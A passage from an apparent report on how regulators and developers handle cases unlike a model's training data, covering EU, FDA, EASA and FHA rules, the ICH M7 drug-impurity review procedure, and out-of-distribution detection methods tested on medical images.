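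A provider can create a binding escalation rule by writing it into the instructions for use, which Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to take measures to follow. If the instructions tell hospitals to send every patient over 60 to a specialist, a hospital that ignores them breaks the law. Such instructions would make the software harder to sell, but a provider may write them to avoid blame for errors on patients the model wasn't built to handle.

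None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, which include medical devices.

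Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore keep using an old diagnostic model for years without meeting Article 14. The regulation also lets the Commission limit particular requirements of the Act where a product law, such as the one on medical devices, gives equal protection.

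Under Article 99, providers and deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Each member state decides how far to fine public bodies, so a public hospital may be fined less than a private one for the same failure.

### Medical devices in the United States and Britain

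The FDA's advice is more detailed than the AI Act but mostly optional. The agency's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), describes what manufacturers should submit to market a device that uses AI. In FDA guidance, "should" means recommended, and even a final version would not be binding.

The FDA's draft guidance recommends that labels describe where the training data came from, how many patients it included and their demographics. It also recommends reporting how well the device performs for important subgroups, such as patients of different ages or patients scanned on different equipment. Labels should list all known limitations, including minor ones. If a dataset included only a few patients with a rare presentation of a disease, for example, the FDA says users may benefit from knowing this when the model suggests that presentation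 as a diagnosis.

This warning helps when the model suggests the rare presentation, because the doctor can look up the label and be cautious. But nothing prompts the doctor to look when the model mistakes the rare presentation for something common. That mistake may well be more likely than wrongly suggesting the rare presentation, since the model has seen so few examples of it.

In an appendix to the draft, the FDA warns that telling users about a significant clinical risk, including poor performance in a subpopulation, may not be enough to control it. A manufacturer whose device performs poorly for patients over 60 may therefore need to do more than print a warning. The draft doesn't prescribe a flag or an expert's review as the remedy.

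Manufacturers should also describe any quality checks that the software runs on its inputs. Such a check may reject a blurred scan but accept a sharp scan of a condition absent from the training data. In the section on cybersecurity, the FDA suggests strict checks that data "conforms to expected patterns", to stop attackers from feeding the model inputs designed to fool it. These checks are closer to a novelty detector, and similar ones could pick out unusual patients, but the FDA proposes them for security.

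The draft focuses more on drift across the whole patient population. It suggests that manufacturers monitor changes in patient demographics, disease prevalence and input data, and tell users what they find. Users may not notice a decline in performance if the process is highly automated, or if the device predicts an outcome that a different doctor sees later. However, the FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for devices that enter the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. It can require a plan for new types of device and for those that need full premarket approval. Separate regulations require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions after they occur.

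Later FDA documents have not filled the gap. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (final guidance, August 2025) covers model changes that the agency authorises in advance. A manufacturer could use such a plan to retrain its model on data from older patients without a new application. This would bring those patients into the training distribution, but it wouldn't help a doctor who sees one before the model is retrained.

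In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes and supports the paper's proposed approach, which would rate a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Both measures describe the device and its task, so the rating would not change when a patient is unlike anyone in the training data. The FDA has since made AI one of its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

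The FDA sets binding conditions for software that screens photographs of the retina. Some of these products are autonomous, meaning they give a result without a specialist reading the image. US federal regulations (eCFR) define the category as prescription software that uses an adaptive algorithm to screen eye images for disease. The FDA order *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device* (2022) placed it in Class II, the middle tier of risk, and attached "special controls" that every such device must meet.

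These controls require the manufacturer to test the device on patients in the conditions where clinics will use it, and to measure how much results vary between operators and between cameras. The manufacturer must also train operators to take good photographs. The label must describe the patients in the clinical study and warn clinics not to use the device for diseases outside its approved purpose. It must also warn that the result is only a screening diagnosis and that patients need to hear about follow-up care.

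The controls reduce the number of unfamiliar images by keeping the cameras, operators and purpose close to those in the study, but they don't require the software to recognise an unfamiliar eye. A clinic using a device approved for diabetic eye disease will refer a patient to a specialist if the software finds that disease. If the patient has a rare tumour instead, the software may correctly report no diabetic disease, and the patient's only protection is the advice to seek follow-up care.

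Britain has no settled rules for AI devices. The MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices, oversees devices under 2002 regulations that don't mention AI. Since June 2025 manufacturers in Great Britain have had stronger duties to monitor devices after sale, but these duties aren't specific to AI and apply equally to devices such as hip implants. In October 2026 US and British officials were still discussing how to build frameworks better suited to generative AI, as RAPS reported in *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

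### Aviation and mortgage lending

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses unfamiliar inputs more directly in the second issue of its machine learning guidance, published in 2024. EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a system's performance is assured, to monitor whether inputs stay within them, and to tell the user when they don't. The monitoring should cover the distribution of the inputs as well as the range of each one.

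Suppose a landing aid learned to recognise runways from images taken in clear weather by day and night, but in rain only by day. Rain at night would pass a monitor that checks weather and time of day separately, because the training images include both rain and night. A monitor that also considers how the conditions are distributed together could catch it. The guidance doesn't need to say how to find a reviewer, because the pilot is already in the cockpit and has the authority to take over. A hospital that adopted the same kind of alert would still have to find a doctor with the right knowledge.

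EASA's guidance isn't law, and the AI Act mostly leaves aircraft to aviation legislation. But the European Union has amended its aviation law so that more of the future rules on AI safety components must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include human oversight.

US mortgage lending requires human review of some loans but has no test for unfamiliar cases. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures home loans against default. Lenders run applications through its automated scorecard, TOTAL, which returns "Accept" or "Refer". The FHA's handbook requires a qualified underwriter to assess each referred loan and bars lenders from rejecting an applicant solely because of the referral. The underwriter applies written standards for debt and credit history, but can allow higher debt payments if the file documents compensating factors such as cash reserves.

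The scorecard refers a loan because the estimated risk is too high for automatic acceptance, whether or not the applicant resembles past borrowers. An applicant with a long record of missed payments may get a "Refer" despite closely resembling thousands of past borrowers, while an applicant unlike any of them may get an "Accept" because the estimated risk is low.

Another rule in the handbook comes closer. Even after an "Accept", the lender must send the loan to manual underwriting if the file contains information the scorecard can't evaluate. For example, a loan officer might find papers from a lawsuit that could leave the applicant with a large debt. The rule doesn't require a novelty score, but it relies on the officer to notice the problem. It also covers only facts the scorecard couldn't take in, so it would miss an unusual combination of ordinary facts that all fit on the form.

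Lenders can follow the referral rule consistently because the trigger is a single word on a report and the handbook tells the underwriter how to decide. A rule for patients unlike those in the training data would need an equally clear trigger. In drug safety, the ICH M7 guideline on impurities provides for expert review of computer predictions.

| Rule | Who must detect an unfamiliar case | Who must review | Record | Penalty |
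|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Nobody for each case; the overseer must be able to spot anomalies | A competent overseer with authority, but no review of each case | Automatic logs, for at least six months | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification | Nobody; people check every match | Two competent people, with some exceptions | Logs that identify the people who checked | Same |
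| FDA draft guidance | Nobody for each case; manufacturers should monitor shifts across patients | Nobody named | Label and, in some cases, a monitoring plan | None for departing from the guidance |
| FDA retinal special controls | Nobody | Nobody before the result; patients need advice on follow-up care | Test results and a label describing the patients studied | FDA enforcement, which can stop sales |
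| EASA guidance | The system monitors its own inputs | The user who receives the alert, such as a pilot | Evidence for EASA's approval | None directly; EASA can withhold approval |
| FHA mortgage rules | Nobody; the scorecard refers risky loans, and the lender looks for facts it can't evaluate | A qualified underwriter | The loan file, with the underwriter's decision | The lender may have to cover the FHA's losses or face sanctions |

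## A rule in use since 2014 for drug impurities

Drugs contain traces of other chemicals, including unused ingredients, by-products of manufacturing and substances that form as the drug ages. Some of these impurities can damage DNA and may cause cancer even at very low doses. *Management of pharmaceutical ICH M7 (Q)SAR predictions* (Hasselgren, Bercu and colleagues, 2020) explains that a company may have hundreds of impurities to assess, and that testing one in the laboratory can require making and purifying a sample first. A (Q)SAR, or (quantitative) structure-activity relationship, model predicts what a chemical does from its structure.

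Since June 2014, the ICH M7 guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) has allowed companies to submit such predictions in place of test results for many impurities. Drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry agree on common standards through the ICH. The procedure now specifies much of what the proposals for hospitals leave open: a check for unfamiliar chemicals, a list of the reviewer's options for handling them, and a cautious default for when the reviewer can't decide.

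### Two models and a domain check

The models predict the result of the Ames test, in which a laboratory exposes bacteria to a chemical and looks for mutations. Chemicals that cause mutations are called mutagens. Under the current guideline, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) Guideline on assessment and control of DNA reactive (mutagenic) impurities* (2023), companies should first search for existing test results. If there are none, the company runs two models, one rule-based and one statistical. The rule-based model contains rules written by experts, many of which describe a "structural alert", a piece of a molecule associated with mutations. The statistical model is trained on thousands of tested chemicals to identify fragments associated with mutations. If neither model finds an alert, the company can treat the impurity as non-mutagenic without testing it.

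The guideline sorts impurities into five classes. Classes 1 and 2 are for known mutagens. An impurity with an alert but no test data goes into Class 3, and the company must either keep it below a strict limit or run an Ames test. An impurity goes into Class 4 if the drug itself or a related compound has the same alert and has tested negative. Class 5 is for impurities with no alert, or with enough data to dismiss one. Companies can treat Classes 4 and 5 as non-mutagenic.

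The usual limit for a mutagenic impurity is 1.5 micrograms a day in a drug that patients take for more than ten years. This corresponds to a theoretical extra lifetime cancer risk of less than 1 in 100,000. For treatments shorter than a month, the limit is 120 micrograms a day.

Both models should also follow the OECD's validation principles, the third of which requires a defined applicability domain. A statistical model might place a chemical outside its domain because it contains a fragment that no training chemical had, or because no training chemical is similar enough. Toxicologists call this an out-of-domain result and distinguish it from an indeterminate result, in which the model has relevant data but the data conflict.

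The guideline allows an expert to review any prediction "if warranted", including an inconclusive one, but doesn't explain how. More than a hundred specialists met in Tokyo in 2016 to discuss this gap (Mishima, Hashizume and colleagues, 2018, *Meeting report, ICH M7 relevant workshop*). They agreed on several things a reviewer should check but not on how similar two chemicals must be before a test of one counts as evidence about the other.

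### What the reviewer can do

In May 2022, ICH approved a companion document with an explicit rule for out-of-domain results. EMA's *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers* (2023) does not allow a company to put an impurity in Class 5 when one of the two models gives an out-of-domain result, unless the company carries out an additional assessment. The FDA already took this view. In *US FDA Experience in the Regulatory Application of (Q)SAR* (2020), FDA scientist Naomi Kruhlak told toxicologists that an out-of-domain result "is not a prediction" and does not count towards Class 5.

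A reviewer has three ways to show that such an impurity is probably harmless. The first is to find similar chemicals that have been through the Ames test. At the Tokyo workshop, a reviewer did this for imidazole, which the statistical model had placed out of domain. Imidazole itself had tested negative, but only in four strains of bacteria, so the reviewer also relied on negative tests of similar chemicals. A reviewer may set aside a similar chemical that is a mutagen if it contains another fragment that more likely explains the result.

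The reviewer can also look for any part of the molecule that could react with DNA, directly or after the body has changed it. *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results* (Amberg, Andaya et al., 2018) gives the example of an impurity that breaks down quickly in water to aniline. Aniline has tested negative, so the impurity went into Class 5. If the unfamiliar fragment is a protecting group, which chemists attach to stop part of a molecule from reacting, the reviewer can run the model on the molecule without that group.

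Another option is to run a second model of the same kind, if the chemical is inside that model's domain. The result isn't always reassuring. For one impurity described by Amberg and colleagues, a second statistical model returned an indeterminate result and picked out a group of atoms called an oxime. The most similar chemicals with that group were mutagens, so the reviewer chose Class 3.

If none of this settles the matter, the company can run an Ames test, whose result overrides the computer predictions, or assume that the impurity is mutagenic and keep it below the limit. This last option makes the procedure much safer, because patients receive almost none of the chemical whether or not it is mutagenic. A doctor treating the 70-year-old whose age group was missing from the training data often has no such option, because either giving or withholding the treatment may harm the patient.

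Like other FDA guidance, the rule is not binding in the United States, and a company can propose a different approach. But the company needs the FDA's approval to sell the drug, so it has a strong reason to explain an out-of-domain result.

The FDA also has a second level of escalation. If an agency reviewer doubts a company's assessment, for example because its conclusion contradicts the models' predictions without explanation, the reviewer can refer it to an in-house group of computational toxicologists. The group can rerun the predictions, search for more test data and do its own expert review. In 2016 it received 217 requests about ICH M7 submissions, covering 473 chemicals. Nine in ten of the requests concerned generic drugs.

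### Two impurities under review

A review can be simple, as it was for an impurity that Amberg and colleagues call Impurity A. The rule-based model predicted that it was not mutagenic. The statistical model placed it out of domain because it contained a fragment absent from the training data and had no close neighbours there. The reviewer compared it with the drug itself, which was out of domain for the same reasons but had tested negative in the laboratory. The two molecules differed only by a hydroxyl group (an oxygen and a hydrogen atom), which does not react with DNA. The reviewer therefore put the impurity in Class 5.

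*The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions* (Foster, Fowkes and colleagues, 2020) describes the review of another chemical, compound 19. The rule-based model found no alert and returned a negative prediction, but flagged an arrangement of fluorine, nitrogen and sulfur atoms that was missing from its reference chemicals. The statistical model gave an out-of-domain result because of the same arrangement. The reviewer searched for Ames tests of other chemicals with that arrangement and found none.

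The reviewer then considered how the chemical reacts. Chemists use Compound 19 to attach fluorine to other molecules. It is electrophilic, meaning it accepts electrons from other molecules, as do many chemicals that bind to DNA. The reviewer put it in Class 3, and its Ames test was positive. If the company had taken "no alert" to mean "safe", it would have missed a mutagen.

Foster and colleagues say a review needs expertise in genetic toxicology, chemistry and drug metabolism, which may require more than one scientist.

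Experts can also reach different conclusions from the same facts. Amberg and colleagues describe an impurity that reacts with water to form hydrazoic acid, for which there is evidence of mutagenicity. But sodium azide, a salt of that acid, did not cause cancer in a two-year animal study. They would accept Class 3, which subjects the impurity to a strict limit, as the cautious choice. With a suitable justification, they would also accept Class 5, which does not impose that limit.

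### How often out-of-domain chemicals are mutagenic

Amberg and colleagues, who include staff of drug companies, software makers and the FDA, wanted to find out how risky out-of-domain results are. They asked companies to run the models on confidential chemicals that already had Ames results. The companies shared the results and predictions without revealing the structures. Most of the chemicals were new to the models, whose developers usually train them on public data.

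The collection held 15,886 chemicals, of which 17.25 percent were mutagens. About 25 percent of the chemicals, or 3,959, had an out-of-domain result from at least one model.

| Statistical model | Rule-based model | Chemicals | Share mutagenic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | 7,978 | 8.1% |
| Positive | Positive | 1,253 | 59.7% |
| Out of domain | Negative | 2,027 | 11.8% |
| Out of domain | Out of domain | 1,558 | 11.8% |
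| Out of domain | Indeterminate | 78 | 28.2% |
| Out of domain | Positive | 296 | 36.2% |

Multiplying each count in the last four rows by its share gives about 552 mutagens among the 3,959 out-of-domain chemicals. That is 14 percent, slightly below the 17.25 percent for the whole collection. Amberg and colleagues suggest that many of these chemicals resemble new drugs that lack reactive features. Toxicologists have spent decades studying the structures that damage DNA, and the models cover most of them.

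The EMA uses similar reasoning to say that a mutagenic structure is "unlikely" to give an out-of-domain result. That is too reassuring, because about one in eight or nine out-of-domain chemicals was a mutagen even when the rule-based model found nothing wrong.

A reviewer needs a narrower comparison, between familiar and unfamiliar chemicals that look safe. Of the chemicals that were in domain for both models and negative in both, 8.1 percent were mutagens. The figure was 11.8 percent when the rule-based model's prediction was negative and the chemical was outside the statistical model's domain. (The paper's text gives 11.3 percent in one place.)

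Only part of the increase seems to come from unfamiliarity. When a chemical is outside the statistical model's domain, there is also no second prediction to reveal the rule-based model's mistakes. The two effects can be separated using the 8,999 chemicals that the rule-based model classified as negative and the statistical model could assess, whatever the statistical model predicted. Of these, 9.9 percent were mutagens, so roughly half of the rise from 8.1 to 11.8 percent comes from losing the second prediction. The other half suggests that the rule-based model was itself a little less reliable on chemicals outside the statistical model's domain.

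Some of the statistical software also calculates a probability that a chemical is mutagenic, even when the chemical is out of domain. Of the 2,027 chemicals in the third row of the table, 1,415 had a probability below 0.2, and 8.8 percent of those were mutagens. The difference between this and the 8.1 percent for two clear negatives could be due to chance. Another 339 had a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, and 17.1 percent of those were mutagens.

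Amberg and colleagues propose that an expert could give the low-probability group a quick visual check for overlooked alerts and reserve detailed review for the rest. In their collection, this would have spared 36 percent of the out-of-domain chemicals a detailed review. The group contained about 125 mutagens, and a quick look at the structures would probably not catch them all. But the guideline already allows a similar risk for familiar chemicals. Companies may put those with two negative predictions in Class 5 without review, and the 7,978 such chemicals included about 646 mutagens, more than there were among all the out-of-domain chemicals.

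A more basic objection to the shortcut is that it relies on a number from a model working outside its domain. In its 2023 framework, the OECD advises regulators not to consider a prediction further when the chemical is clearly outside the domain, unless there is a valid justification. The Amberg data provide some justification, because the mutagen rate roughly doubled between the two probability bands. A company using different software would need to check that its scores also remain informative outside the domain, and how low to set the cut-off depends on how many missed mutagens are acceptable.

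Amberg and colleagues oppose treating every out-of-domain chemical as mutagenic, although this would be simpler, because the extra tests and controls would raise costs and delay new medicines. About 3,400 of the out-of-domain chemicals in this collection, or 86 percent, would have been treated as mutagenic unnecessarily.

The data have several weaknesses. Nobody could compare the structures, so the collection may include some duplicates. Different programs report results in different terms, which the researchers had to translate into common categories. The published categories also add up to 98 fewer chemicals than the stated total. More seriously, companies have mostly tested impurities that already had an alert, so the tested chemicals may not be typical. The Ames test is also not perfectly repeatable, so some apparent misses may be errors in the test.

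The study's main limitation is that it tested the software and not the reviewers. It shows how many of the out-of-domain chemicals were mutagens, but not how many of those mutagens an expert would have identified.

### How companies and the FDA resolve the results

Out-of-domain results are common in real applications. In the new drugs approved in 2016 and 2017, 18 percent of the impurities had an out-of-domain result, according to a conference talk that Amberg and colleagues cite. Companies used expert knowledge to resolve 70 percent of these cases and another model for 6 percent. They tested or controlled the impurity in 21 percent and did nothing further in 3 percent. Under the answer that ICH approved in 2022, doing nothing further would no longer be enough to put an impurity in Class 5.

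Kruhlak reports that the FDA's own scientists instead resolve most out-of-domain results with a second statistical model, and that they apply expert knowledge to every analysis they run. A second model is quick to use, but it may have been trained on much the same public data as the first. It can then place the chemical inside its domain simply because it defines the boundary differently. A company that tried enough models might find one that gave the answer it wanted, so a reviewer should check why the two models disagree about the domain.

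Between May 2016 and April 2017, the FDA analysed 519 impurities with software from three makers and then had experts review the results. The experts agreed with the combined prediction 87 percent of the time. They changed 2.1 percent of the negative predictions to positive and 4.2 percent of the positive ones to negative. They changed 61 percent of the indeterminate predictions to negative and 11 percent to positive, and left 28 percent unchanged.

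The figures for indeterminate results do not cover out-of-domain chemicals. An expert reviewing an indeterminate result can examine the conflicting training examples and often finds that some are irrelevant, but for a chemical like compound 19 there are no examples to examine.

The *COM guidance statement (G11)* (2026), from the Committee on Mutagenicity, which advises the British government on chemicals that damage DNA, reports that expert review overturned 75 percent of the out-of-domain results in a later FDA study of 1,002 impurities. The word "overturned" is misleading, because an out-of-domain result contains no prediction that could be wrong. The figure presumably means that experts reached a conclusion in three-quarters of these cases, but it doesn't show that their conclusions were right.

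The study also found that experts changed 26 percent of all default predictions, twice the share in the earlier FDA review. This finding comes from *Is expert review an essential step when assessing mutagenic potential*, a summary by Lhasa Limited, which makes one of the models. The external check against known Ames results covered only 36 compounds.

Foster and colleagues, who also work for Lhasa, tested accuracy directly on a small scale. They reviewed a set of compounds that the organisers of a 2019 workshop had expected to be difficult for the software, and compared 17 of their conclusions with Ames results. The software's combined predictions were right for 5 compounds, and the experts were right for 11. Missed mutagens fell from three to two and false positives from six to three. The experts gave both out-of-domain compounds a definite call or an equivocal one. The result is encouraging,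 but it is little evidence of how accurate routine reviews are, because the compounds were few and all chosen to be difficult.

### Keeping the procedure up to date

An out-of-domain result can become outdated during the years it takes to develop a drug, because software makers add newly tested chemicals to their training data. Hasselgren and colleagues ran old and new versions of six models on 3,367 public chemicals that resembled drug impurities. The new versions generally gave fewer out-of-domain results. Depending on the model, 0.6 to 4 percent of all the chemicals moved from out of domain to negative, and 0.1 to 0.9 percent moved from out of domain to positive.

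These changes suggest that most of the newly covered chemicals were harmless, but the study can't confirm this because the researchers deliberately chose chemicals with no Ames results. They advise companies to re-evaluate their original predictions after settling on the commercial manufacturing process. A draft of the ICH questions and answers likewise recommended rerunning the models before applying to market the drug, though not with every software update.

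Companies can also extend a model themselves. According to Amberg and colleagues, if many related impurities are out of domain, adding the tested drug to the training data is often enough to bring them into the domain. The addition may also change the model's predictions, so the company has to document what it added and show that the revised model is still valid.

The OECD's 2023 framework added principles for judging individual predictions, since even a valid model can give an unacceptable prediction. When software automatically reports that a chemical is in domain, a regulator should be able to verify this independently. The framework also warns that a model built on alerts may return a negative only because the data used to build it didn't cover a fragment of the chemical. The rule-based prediction for compound 19 was such a negative. Software makers still disagree about how to label these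 predictions. Hasselgren and colleagues counted them as out of domain, while Lhasa prefers to report a negative with an unclassified feature. A company that counts them as plain negatives will send fewer chemicals to review.

By 2025 the software included the review procedure. *ICH M7*, a page by Instem, which sells the Leadscope models, describes a program that combines predictions and test data, guides the expert through the review and records the reasons for the final class. According to the page, regulators of veterinary drugs and pesticide residues now use similar approaches.

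In its February 2026 statement, the Committee on Mutagenicity recommended a thorough expert review whenever a chemical is outside a model's domain, with the use of a further model optional. It also noted that current models seem unreliable for genetic damage that the Ames test doesn't measure, such as broken chromosomes. For such damage, a reviewer can't assume that a second model will help, even when the chemical is inside that model's domain.

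## How to detect an unfamiliar case

The software that drug companies use to assess impurities has a built-in test of whether a chemical is familiar. A hospital that wants a similar test for patients must choose one, and the options range from checking values against a list of minimums and maximums to comparing several models. These tests need different data and miss different cases, and even a test that detects unfamiliar patients may be poor at finding the model's mistakes.

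### Ranges and convex hulls

A range check stores the lowest and highest value of each feature in the training data and flags any record with a value outside them. It needs only two numbers per feature, so a manufacturer can publish it without sharing patient records. It flags the 70-year-old but passes the 50-year-old Hispanic patient. One bad entry can also make a range too wide. If someone mistyped a training patient's age as 110, the check would pass every older patient up to that age.

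The convex-hull test detects the 50-year-old, but it requires the training records, and with many features it flags almost everyone. Balestriero and colleagues, who put that threshold at about 100 features, add that some models outperform humans while extrapolating, so being outside the hull is a poor indicator of accuracy. Yousefzadeh and Cao reply that many applications have only 10 to 50 features, and that extrapolation can be common and still matter to the person affected.

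The reply holds for 10 features but may not hold for 50. Balestriero and colleagues used a neural network to turn each image in three standard collections into 512 numbers. They then picked 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random and measured the share of test images that fell inside the hull of the training images. With a network already trained on photographs, the share was 90 to 95 percent for 10 numbers, 21 to 52 percent for 20, and 0 to 14 percent for 30. The training sets held at least 50,000 images, more than many hospitals could supply.

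The hull test may work better on patient records, because it depends on the number of independent directions in which the data vary, not the number of columns. If a table already lists weight in kilograms, a second column that repeats it in pounds adds no new direction. In the veterans' records that Yousefzadeh and Cao studied, only about 15 percent of cases were outside the hull. A developer can find this figure for any dataset by setting aside some ordinary cases and checking how many fall outside the hull. If most do, the test can't help choose which cases to review.

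Checking whether a medical image lies outside the convex hull of the training data does not help decide which images need human review. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that in image classification every test image was outside the hull, and that considerable extrapolation remained when each image was reduced to 64 features. Under a hull rule, a radiologist would have to review every scan, and the disclosure clause that Yousefzadeh and Cao drafted would add the same statement to each one.

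Reducing the images to two dimensions doesn't make the hull test reliable. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight popular reduction methods to the corners of a many-dimensional cube. Each corner lies outside the convex hull of the others, but many appeared to be inside it in the resulting pictures. A rule for images therefore has to measure how far a scan is from the training data, not just whether it is outside their convex hull.

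### Distances, densities and disagreement

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a record is from the average training record, allowing for how the features vary together. Its square is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the new record, μ is the average record and Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the spread of each feature and the relationships between them.

Suppose a model uses two blood measurements, haemoglobin and haematocrit (the percentage of the blood's volume that is red cells). In the training data, haemoglobin averages 14 grams per decilitre, with a standard deviation of 2 and a range of 8 to 20. Haematocrit averages 42 percent, with a standard deviation of 6 and a range of 24 to 60. Red cells carry the haemoglobin, so the two measurements rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9.

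A new patient has a haemoglobin of 17 and a haematocrit of 33. Both are well within range, so a range check passes the record. But haemoglobin is 1.5 standard deviations above average (a = 1.5) and haematocrit is 1.5 below (b = −1.5). For two features, the formula becomes

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²) = 8.55 / 0.19 = 45

A patient with a haemoglobin of 17 and a haematocrit of 51 is also 1.5 standard deviations from average on each measurement, but has a D² of only 2.4, because high values of the two usually occur together. If the data follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about 31 percent of patients have a higher D² than this second patient, and fewer than one in a billion have a higher D² than the first. Red cells don't normally hold as much haemoglobin as the first patient's results imply, so a reviewer would probably suspect a faulty sample and repeat the test.

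For images, developers usually apply the formula to a model's internal features, the numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its answer. There can be too many features for this to be practical. *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Woodland, Patel and colleagues, 2024) examines software that outlines the liver on scans. For one model, inverting the covariance matrix took about 2.6 hours and storing the result took 75.5 gigabytes, and the distances were no better than chance at finding the software's failures. Principal component analysis, which replaces the features with fewer combinations that keep most of the variation, reduced the calculation to about three seconds and made the distances far more informative.

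Mahalanobis distance works badly when the training data form separate clusters. In the earlier example of patients aged 25 to 35 or 50 to 60, the average age is about 43, so a 43-year-old gets a distance of almost zero.

A nearest-neighbour test would detect the gap, because the closest training patient is seven years older. The novelty score is ‖f(x) − f(zₖ)‖, the straight-line distance between the features of the new case x and those of its k-th closest training case zₖ. Setting k above 1 prevents a single mistyped record from making similar new cases look familiar. But a large k can make a small group look unfamiliar even if the training data includes it. Woodland and colleagues got many of their best results with k at 256. DermAssist had 46 training samples of the darkest skin type, so at that setting, at least 210 of the 256 nearest neighbours of a patient with that skin type would have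 lighter skin. The software also has to keep the features of every training case, which may be a problem if hospitals supplied the data on condition that it stay private.

A density model estimates how probable each record is under the training distribution and flags the improbable ones. Many medical researchers look for unfamiliar records with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. Reconstruction is usually worse for unfamiliar records, so the error can serve as the novelty score. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can give the trained autoencoder to another hospital without sharing any patient's record. The paper advises training the autoencoder on different patients from those used for the prediction model.

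Autoencoders can react to a hospital's record-keeping instead of its patients. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) compared intensive care records from three Dutch hospitals and found that two reported the same heart enzyme differently, one as a mass and the other as an activity level. They had to discard the values and keep only whether each patient had been tested.

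Missing data can make an unfamiliar record look familiar. Suppose a record has 100 unrelated, normally distributed measurements. The most probable record has every measurement exactly at the average, so both a density model and Mahalanobis distance (D) rate it as the most familiar record possible. But real patients have a D² of about 100, and practically none comes near zero. If the hospital's software fills gaps with average values, a record of perfect averages more likely belongs to someone who has had no tests. Developers should therefore check how much of a record is missing before they compute any distance.

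Disagreement among models can reveal an unfamiliar case without any comparison with the training data. The developer trains several versions of a model, as Kompa and colleagues did, and uses the standard deviation of their answers as the score. Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less computation, runs one network several times with random parts switched off. A hospital that buys a finished product usually can't use either method without the manufacturer's help.

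The versions may also agree because they share a wrong assumption. The model described earlier, which estimated a treatment's benefit from age alone, used the score z = 0.1 × (age − 45). If two other versions use 0.09 and 0.11 instead of 0.1, the three estimates range from 79 to 84 percent for a 60-year-old, from 90 to 94 percent for a 70-year-old, and from 98 to 99 percent for a 90-year-old. The disagreement shrinks as patients get further from the training data, because all three versions are built on the assumption that the benefit keeps rising with age.

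### Tests on medical images

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A detector that assigns scores at random has an AUROC of 50 percent, and a perfect detector has 100 percent.

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detectors on 14 sets of medical images. It used three classifiers, trained to recognise dividing cells on tissue slides, instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI. Each detector had to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The table shows AUROC for images that differ from the training data but still resemble it, such as slides of other cancers, instruments from other operations, and brain scans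 of patients with strokes or tumours.

| Detector | Tissue slides | Surgical videos | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, several network layers | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% |
| The classifier's own confidence | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% |

The instrument classifier's confidence was almost useless for detecting unfamiliar images. When it predicted a grasper, a gripping tool, its confidence averaged 79 percent on familiar images and 94 percent on unfamiliar images of robotic surgery on pigs.

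Gutbrod and colleagues call the figures in the top row potentially misleading, because the method mainly detects differences in equipment and image quality, which affect the edges and colours that a network's early layers respond to. It did much worse when slides from the same scanner and institution showed a different type of cell. It also needs some unfamiliar images in advance to set its weights. A hospital that used it could expect warnings about a new scanner but might get none about a new disease in images from the old scanner.

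The detectors also did poorly on moderate smoke in the surgical videos. This smoke comes from burning tissue to stop bleeding. Missing it may be harmless, since it often appeared in parts of the picture with no instrument. *OpenMIBOOD* still counts it as a miss because the benchmark tests whether a detector can tell sets of images apart, not whether it can find the classifier's mistakes.

Unfamiliar scans were more clearly a source of error in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025), which tested software that outlines lung tumours on CT. The test used 140 scans of lung cancer and 1,916 other scans, including chest scans of patients with blood clots in the lungs and abdominal scans of patients with kidney cancer. The software marked at least one supposed tumour on almost 90 percent of the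 other scans. This high rate was partly by design, since the researchers had chosen scans of people with other conditions or none.

Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 99 percent on the abdominal scans, but 87 percent on the scans with blood clots and 85 percent on chest scans of people who had tested negative for COVID-19. A threshold that accepted 95 percent of the lung cancer scans also accepted 45 percent of the scans with clots and 58 percent of the COVID-negative ones. An abdominal scan sent to the wrong program is easier to catch than a chest scan with the wrong disease, on which a false tumour is also more believable.

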